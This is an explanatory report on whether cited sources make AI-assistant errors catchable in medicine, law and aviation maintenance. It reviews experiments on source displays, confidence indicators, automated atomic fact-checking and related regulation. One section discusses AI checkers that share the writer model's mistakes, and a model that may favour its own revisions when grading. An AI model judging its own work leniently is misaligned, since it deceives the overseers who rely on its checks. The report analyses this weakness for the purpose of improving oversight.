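A careful user would seldom find an error. With an error rate of 5% and a 65% chance of catching each error, a user would find one in about 31 checks. If the error rate fell to 1%, it would take about 154 checks. At that rate, a doctor who checked ten answers a day would find an error about once every three working weeks, and might reasonably wonder whether checking was worth the effort.

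Even if everyone stopped checking at that point, only 10 wrong answers in 1,000 would go undetected, compared with 46 in the original example. That would be a clear improvement, but the assistant's good record would give users little reason to suspect those 10.

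## Which designs make errors easier to catch?

Developers can make sources quicker to read, point users towards doubtful answers, have software check an answer before anyone sees it, or change what the user has to do. People look at sources more when they are more prominent, but there is little sign that they check them more thoroughly. The evidence for warning signals and automatic checks is stronger, although one medical fact-checker missed about half of the false statements in most of its tests.

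### Making the check cheaper

People rely less on an AI's advice when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves, according to research that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises. Many citations are hard to check. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 academic peer reviewers. When checking citations, 63% had trouble finding the exact passage and 40% had trouble accessing the source. Showing the source text beside the claim would help with both problems. It would do less for the 43% who struggled because they didn't know the subject.

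Two experiments compared ways of displaying sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 US adults questioned a chatbot about a disputed topic, such as universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. One version of the chatbot showed no sources. The others showed them in a list that people had to expand, on a card that appeared when they hovered over a citation, in a footer below the answer, or in a sidebar aligned with the claims.

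On average, people moved the mouse over a source card about 27 times with the footer and 24 times with the sidebar, compared with about 5 times with the hover card and 4 with the expandable list. Some of this difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over cards that are always visible. With every layout, people clicked on sources less than once on average.

Compared with people who saw no sources, those with the footer or sidebar reported learning less, and three of the four layouts reduced interest in the topic. These disadvantages mostly shrank as the number of citations grew. Based on the paper's coefficients, the loss in reported learning would disappear at about 25 citations. The sidebar also made people agree more with the claim under discussion, which is worrying because it is supposed to encourage scrutiny. Layout had few effects on how people rated the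 chatbot's answers, and those few could easily be chance, given how many effects the researchers tested.

The second experiment, reported in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), compared the same four source layouts among 372 people. Participants first watched a video on how to check sources, and their essays had to cite at least four sources. Each participant saw about 26 citations.

| Layout | Mouse over a source card | Sources opened | Total reading time |
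|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 5.5 times | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 6.2 times | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.0 times | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 33.1 times | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People with the hover card opened the fewest sources, probably because the preview seemed enough. That is efficient if the preview contains the evidence, but users could miss a misgrounded claim if it shows only a title and a relevant-looking snippet. The expandable list took the most effort to use and led to the most reading.

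The layouts had no measurable effect on trust. An AI model also scored the essays for critical thinking. People who had the sidebar scored lower than those with the expandable list when there were few citations but higher when there were many, with the crossover at roughly 18. A sidebar might therefore suit a medical answer with 30 references better than an answer about a single torque value.

Neither experiment included planted errors, so neither shows which layout helps people notice a false claim. Other studies give only indirect evidence. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a display that shows each claim with excerpts from the evidence and marks whether the excerpts support it. Participants' revisions suggested that they took in more information than with an ordinary display. But users of *PaperTrail* (2026), which also sets claims beside evidence, complained that it was cluttered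 on a small laptop and let them read only a line or two at a time, and a mechanic using a phone would have even less room.

A good display can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts trusted incorrect AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations.

When the source text appears beside a claim, readers can spot a fabricated citation or a claim the source doesn't support in seconds, provided the text comes straight from the document. They can catch a wrong inference only if they also redo the reasoning. They would need to see the document's date to spot an outdated source, and the range of serial numbers it covers to spot the wrong manual. Catching an omission would require enough of the surrounding text, which takes longer to read.

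### Directing attention

A warning can help users check the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a warning flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Users would see 135 warnings, 40 of them on wrong answers. If they checked every flagged answer and caught 65% of the errors among them, they would catch 26. Checking 135 answers at random would catch about four.

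This depends on the signal being accurate and on people understanding it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested whether people respond to such signals, which they call factuality indicators. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

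Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a confidence label, a confidence percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. An arbitrary confidence signal changed their judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small, and the indicators often did no better than having no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

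People rated the medical answers lower whatever the indicator. The researchers also say that confidence indicators are less effective for medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how the indicators affected perceived accuracy.

The experiment probably understates how much a good indicator could help, because participants saw one static picture, couldn't open a source and had no decision to make. It also didn't test an indicator that was usually right. But users may misread even an accurate indicator. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some understood confidence as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that came from its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

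Warren and colleagues describe earlier work in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. Verbal warnings such as "I'm not sure, but..." can also change how much people rely on an answer, though the effect depends heavily on the wording.

The strongest evidence from professionals comes from a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave them six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

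The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

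Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain could matter, because flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 12 points in a similar trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. But the confidence interval is wide, so the true effect could be small.

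The abstract reports only an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the physicians became better at rejecting wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points, but some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than most doctors would meet in practice. If the light rarely turned red, physicians might start to ignore it.

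How an assistant explains its advice may also affect whether users catch its errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors are familiar with that format.

A warning can point to any of the five kinds of failure if its source detects the problem. A model with good knowledge of a field might flag an outdated treatment or a missing precaution, even when the cited passage looks fine. Users can read the warning in a second or two, but they spend more time on the checks it prompts, including checks of answers that are right.

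### Checking by machine

Software can check every claim, including the ones users would never open. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, describe a system that does this for questions about cancer. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that makes sense alone and that someone could verify, such as which type of breast cancer a drug treats. The system works in five steps:

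1. It retrieves seven passages from medical guidelines and writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically seven.
3. For each fact, it retrieves seven new passages and judges the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections.

The new search in step 3 matters because the first search looks for passages that match the question, and these may not cover every claim in the answer. Searching again improved the results. The system can also link each fact to a guideline passage, and in one test its first choice was correct 75% of the time.

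People with medical training then assessed the system's verdicts and corrections. The first row below covers the questions that the researchers used to tune the system, so the other rows give a better idea of its performance.

| Questions | False facts detected | "False" verdicts that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
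| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 44% | 97% | 40% | 6% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

The corrections improved more answers than they made worse, especially in the real cases, where the questions were more complex. In the best of the four tests, 40% of answers improved. The abstract describes this as "a 40% improvement in overall answer quality", which is a different measure. Some of the paper's more detailed figures conflict with one another.

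An automated checker that misses about half of the errors could still protect users more than their own occasional clicks on citations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers each contain one false fact. A checker that detected 47% of these errors would leave about 26, while users who checked 12% of answers would leave about 46. However, users might check less if they knew that software had already checked the answers.

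*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system with the same limit. Its repair step received only the answers that a detector had flagged. The detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing hallucinations, so the system never tried to fix them.

Checking each claim against the sources can expose fabricated citations and claims that the cited sources don't support. It may also catch a wrong inference if the system treats the conclusion as a separate claim. A claim based on an outdated guideline will pass if that guideline is the one in the collection. The check also can't detect a missing warning, because there is no claim to check. Users have nothing extra to read unless the system flags a claim, but Vladika and colleagues report that checking uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone, which makes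 it slower and more expensive.

Better citations also don't necessarily mean better answers. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on 750 cases based on patient records. They cited the correct record numbers at least 98.5% of the time, so checking those numbers revealed almost nothing about which combination was better. Whether the evidence supported a conclusion depended largely on the software, and whether the conclusion was correct depended on the model.

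### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

In the main tests by Vladika and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the answers, judged the facts and made the corrections. A model that misreads a guideline when writing an answer may make the same mistake when checking it.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a checker reviews its answers. Sixty of the errors are careless slips, and the checker catches 80% of them. The other 40 come from a misunderstanding that the model and the checker share, and the checker catches only 10% of those. It would catch 52 errors in total, even though a test with planted slips would suggest that it catches 80%.

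Retrieving new evidence reduces the problem because the checker can use a text instead of relying on memory. But both searches will fail if they use the same collection and it lacks the right manual. Using a model from another company, or one trained separately for checking, such as Med-V1, may also help, though models that learned from similar text can still share mistakes.

The same difficulty affects evaluation. Vladika and colleagues also compared their method, atomic fact-checking, with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. On a benchmark of medical cases, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from Self-Refine and 1.1 from atomic fact-checking, while smaller models gained more from atomic fact-checking. GPT-4o also judged the answers, so it may have favoured those it had revised itself.

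In the nudge trial, the three rating models came from different companies, but one of them, GPT-5.1, had also written the advice. The researchers then added errors to that advice on purpose, and GPT-5.1 may detect these more easily than errors it makes itself.

### A trial of evidence checks on care plans

UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*, registered as NCT07718893, is a planned test of machine checking in real clinics. CITE compares an AI-written care plan with a fixed collection of medical evidence and warns the clinician about specific hazards. Each warning includes an exact quotation and a citation, and the clinician decides what to do.

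The trial is expected to enrol 240 patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It will randomly assign them to care from a clinician without AI, care with an AI plan and basic safety rules, or care with the same kind of plan plus CITE. The hazards CITE looks for include a drug that is dangerous given the patient's diagnosis or test results, an allergy conflict, and a quantity that the evidence contradicts. CITE also looks for high-risk medicines and guideline-recommended treatments that are missing from the plan. Most citation checks can't look for such omissions, but CITE can because it compares the plan with the patient's record as well as with published evidence.

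The researchers will measure how accurately CITE finds hazards, how many warnings it gives per visit and how often clinicians accept them. The number matters because an earlier trial of a different system, which gave about 30 or more warnings per visit, found no benefit. At 20 seconds each, 30 warnings would take ten minutes.

The trial is too small to show whether CITE reduces harm, because serious hazards are rare. It is listed as not yet accepting patients, and no results appear to be public. Its sponsor, the company Waymark, has also registered a trial of another checking system. According to Tundra Space's *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care*, that trial will test whether the system reduces safety failures when physicians work with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has not started recruiting either.

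### Changing the task

The designs below change what the assistant provides or what people have to do with it. The evidence from professionals is mostly indirect.

| Design | Failures it can prevent or catch | Time cost | Evidence from professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse when evidence is thin | Answers invented after a failed search | The user has to look elsewhere | Tests of legal tools, but not of how lawyers respond to refusals |
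| Show only the source passage | Misquotation, misgrounded claims and the assistant's own wrong inferences | The user reads and interprets the text | Ten aircraft technicians searched for tasks |
| Ask for the user's answer first | Any kind, if the user already knows enough | The user does the task before seeing the advice | Physicians using CORA did this, with no comparison group |
| Require a second reader | Any kind, if the reader looks beyond the citation | Up to twice the checking time | Survey and interviews with peer reviewers |
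| Audit a sample | Any kind, in the answers sampled | Depends on the sample | Advice for academic researchers |

**Refusal** prevents errors only if the assistant detects that its evidence is inadequate. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had rated its search results sufficient, and CORA was still wrong in one decision out of eight. The Stanford test of Ask Practical Law AI showed that frequent refusals don't guarantee reliable answers.

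An assistant can also send doubtful cases to a person. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) assesses the evidence to decide which outputs people should review. The researchers simulated a three-level version of this process. A simulation can show how many cases would go to reviewers, but not how many errors busy clinicians would then notice.

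**Showing only the source passage** keeps the assistant from misstating it. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes VerbatimRAG, a system that returns only exact text from the documents it searches. Jo's aircraft search tool goes further and opens the official manual. With both, the user must still notice when a passage is outdated or covers a different machine, and a short extract can leave out a warning.

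In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people took three times as long to verify cited sentences that GPT-4 had written freely as to verify sentences from quoted answers. But they found the freely written answers much more useful. Quoted passages often contained irrelevant material or didn't suit the question. A technician looking up a torque value may need only a table row and its headings. A doctor asking about a patient with several conditions would have to combine the quoted passages without help.

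**Asking for the user's answer first** is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they accept a recommendation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that earlier designs of this kind reduced overreliance. This might help professionals, who can be misled by wrong suggestions. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

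Physicians using CORA answered before seeing its advice, and they mostly kept their correct answers when that advice was wrong. The studies differ too much to show that answering first was the reason. Answering first also suits diagnosis better than looking up a torque value.

**A second reader** may be as short of time as the first. Academic peer reviewers, for example, are specialists with the citations in front of them, but 88% of those in the survey by Fang and colleagues named lack of time as an obstacle to checking them. One reviewer they interviewed thought checking citations was mainly the author's job, and another thought that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might matter.

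Reviewers also receive little guidance on checking citations. Of the 188 who read the official instructions, only 14 had seen detailed advice on it. Those who were more aware of such guidance reported checking more, although conscientious reviewers may be more likely to read it. About 97% of the academics contacted did not complete the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most. A law firm that requires a second reader would probably catch more errors by telling that reader what to check, such as whether each quotation exists and whether the case is still good law, than by asking for a general review.

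**Auditing** means checking a sample of answers thoroughly. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises researchers to check every reference that a chatbot writes from memory, but only a quarter of the items when a tool extracts them from papers it has retrieved. The 25% is a rule of thumb, and for estimating an error rate, the number of answers checked matters more than the percentage. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁵), and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor must check about 300 answers and find no mistakes.

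An auditor has time for checks that an ordinary user doesn't. An auditor of a repair assistant could compare each sampled answer with the full procedure, confirm that the manual covers the right serial numbers and redo any calculations. These checks could expose all five kinds of failure. An audit can lead to corrections for later users, but it comes too late for a technician who has already followed a procedure with a missing step.

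## Do regulators, courts and professional bodies accept a citation as a safeguard?

US medical-device law comes closest to accepting a citation as a safeguard. Software that recommends treatments to doctors can be exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, it lets the doctors review the basis for its recommendations. US courts are stricter and expect lawyers to verify their sources, whatever tool they use. Aviation rules require mechanics to use the methods in the current manual. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some companies to help users stay aware of automation bias.

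### Medicine: the doctor must be able to check

Congress created the US exemption in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions in the U.S. Code's *§ 360j*. It must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on the software. Software that fails a condition may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale.

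The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in non-binding guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026 and corrected on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

The FDA expects more than a link. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers identify their sources, with the date or version of any guideline, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. It also recommends that the output point out missing patient data. For drug interaction alerts, the guidance does recommend a direct link to a trusted, up-to-date source.

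In one FDA example, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on the drugs' labels. In another, a similar program for cancer drugs passes because it does all three. These requirements could help a doctor notice that a source is real but unsuitable for the patient.

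The test requires only that doctors be able to review the evidence, so a product wouldn't fail simply because its users never opened a source. The guidance comes closest to considering actual behaviour when it says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing. Such testing could show whether doctors can find and understand the evidence, but not how often they would look for it on a working day.

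The FDA excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the evidence and because urgency increases automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. An ordinary appointment might not count as time-critical, yet few doctors would have time during one to check the long reference list in a typical OpenEvidence answer. The guidance advises developers to put the most relevant evidence first to avoid information overload.

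The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In deciding, it must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice. But doctors who do review it can still be misled, as some of the physicians who used CORA were.

### Law: the lawyer has to check

In *United States v. Farris*, the case of the false quotations from CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts". It based this on their duties of competence and candour (honesty towards the court). It also cited two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with relevant technology. Rule 5.3 covers supervising non-lawyer staff, and the court found that Howe had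 fallen short by leaving staff to supervise the AI's work.

The court said the risks of relying on AI reflexively are "well documented" and cited the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI. Pleading ignorance of those risks is therefore unlikely to work as a defense for a lawyer.

Using a reputable product doesn't help either. The court held that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It cited the Stanford test by Magesh and colleagues, which covered an earlier Westlaw product rather than the CoCounsel version that Howe used. Published error rates can thus count against users by making it harder to argue that trusting the tool was reasonable. The opinion doesn't discuss whether Thomson Reuters, which wasn't a party to the case, bore any responsibility.

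The court also rejected the idea that citing real cases excused the errors. By that reasoning, a lawyer couldn't defend a misleading brief by showing that every link in it led to a real document.

Some courts have added their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule can cover people who represent themselves, who aren't bound by lawyers' conduct rules and account for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database.

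Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could be read narrowly, requiring the filer to check only the reference and any quotation. That check could miss an error like the one in *Farris*, where the brief gave a genuine reference for *United States v. Washington* but reported the outcome backwards. The duty described by the Sixth Circuit clearly extends to what the cited case decided. A confirmation also shows only that someone claims to have checked, though it may prompt some people to do so and should make a careless filing easier to punish.

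Even checking that a case exists can go wrong. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling. Westlaw and Lexis imported the invented opinion's text and linked its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Both services now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented authorities, but they have sometimes linked a fake citation to a real case with the same reference number.

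### Aviation: the mechanic has to follow the current manual

The US regulation *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, published in the eCFR, requires aircraft mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or airworthiness instructions, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration. The methods in an airline's own maintenance manual are generally acceptable too.

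The section doesn't mention summaries or AI. A mechanic who followed an accurate summary might well be using the prescribed method, but would have to compare the summary with the manual to confirm it. Referring to a real figure wouldn't have made the invented Cessna antenna procedure an approved method.

European rules, which the UK has largely kept, are more specific about copies. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *M.A.401 Maintenance data* requires work cards either to transcribe the maintenance data accurately or to make "precise reference" to the task. Its *145.A.45 Maintenance data* sets a similar rule for maintenance organisations. They may change an instruction only under a set procedure, must show that the result is at least as good, and must tell the instruction's author.

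A generated summary isn't a transcription, and one that drops or reorders steps could be an unauthorised change. A link to the exact task might count as a precise reference, provided the mechanic then works from the linked text. Jo's search tool for aircraft tasks takes this approach by opening the certified page.

The manual also has to be up to date. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *FAQ n.19104*, an organisation should be able to show that its data is current, whatever the source. If a customer supplies the data, subscribing to the customer's updates isn't enough, and the organisation must also check with the original author. If the data is unavailable or out of date, the organisation may not do the work. The same rules probably apply to an AI vendor's copy of the manual. An assistant could make it easier to check that the manual is current by showing the revision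 number beside each citation.

The rules also cover mistakes in the manual itself. Sassofia (2017), a training company, quotes a European requirement that maintenance organisations have procedures for reporting inaccurate or ambiguous instructions to whoever wrote them.

These are aviation rules, so they don't cover a mechanic who asks an assistant about a truck or a loader.

### The EU's AI Act: the user must be able to stay alert

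The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

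Being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. It is also hard to establish whether a company has met the requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty about awareness, and argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective.

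Article 14 requires people to check a system's output in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The article contains no similar rule for checking a drug dose or a torque value.

Many cited-answer assistants may fall outside Article 14. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products, their safety components and a list of specified uses, so an assistant doesn't qualify merely because a professional uses it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" from the definition of a safety component. Software whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one. Whether an assistant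 that supplies brake torques is a safety component could be disputed, and its maker might also argue that a separate search tool isn't a component of the vehicle.

In civil aviation, the Act works indirectly, because the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Commission must also add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

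The amendments also delayed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay as the most consequential of the changes, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Even after the obligations apply, companies can keep selling a type of system that was already on the market, as long as they don't significantly change its design. It is not yet clear whether replacing an assistant's language model would count as such a change.

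A weaker duty covers ordinary assistants too. Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, but the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### What the rules leave to chance

| Rule | What it requires | How an error could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Doctors can review the basis for a recommendation | Nobody opens the evidence, or a doctor misjudges it |
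| Lawyers' duty to verify | Lawyers check both citations and propositions | The lawyer skips the check and nobody notices |
| Florida's filing rule | Filings confirm that authorities exist and are accurately cited | The filer confirms this without looking |
| Aviation maintenance rules | Mechanics use current, approved methods | The mechanic trusts a faulty summary or misreads the manual |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand and override the system, and stay aware of automation bias | The user knows about the bias but accepts the answer anyway |

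A regulator can assess whether a product lets users check its answers before anyone uses it, but the protection this gives depends on how often users check. A duty to check applies directly to users' behaviour, but courts usually learn of a breach only after someone has filed a bad brief. Working from the original source avoids errors in the generated text but takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

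### Should the vendor share responsibility?

Professionals and equipment owners currently carry most of the responsibility. The eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes an aircraft's owner or operator "primarily responsible" for its airworthiness, and the rules published by EASA make the owner responsible in the EU.

There are good reasons to leave responsibility with professionals. The doctor knows the patient and the mechanic can read the machine's serial number, while the vendor may have only a one-line question. A professional can also read beyond the linked passage, ask a colleague or stop work. Some professionals would check less if they could blame the software, and vendors who feared lawsuits might make their assistants refuse more questions.

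The case for shifting some responsibility to vendors is that they can do things individual users can't. Suppose 5,000 technicians each ask ten questions a day, and checking an answer takes one minute. Checking every answer would take about 830 hours a day in total. The vendor could label each manual with the right serial numbers once, which would prevent many wrong-manual errors even for technicians who never check. Vendors can also test thousands of answers and record how often users open the sources. A vendor that bears none of the cost of errors has less reason to do this work and more freedom to advertise its links as proof of reliability.

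Vendors are better placed to ensure that a quotation is genuine, that a manual is current and that an overturned case carries a warning, while professionals are better placed to decide whether a sound source fits the patient, client or machine in front of them. Employers also affect how carefully sources are checked. If a hospital schedules appointments too tightly for doctors to read the evidence, careful checking is unlikely, however good the links are.

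Giving vendors more responsibility doesn't have to excuse the professional. A court could discipline a lawyer for filing a false quotation, and the law could let the client seek compensation from the company whose software generated it.
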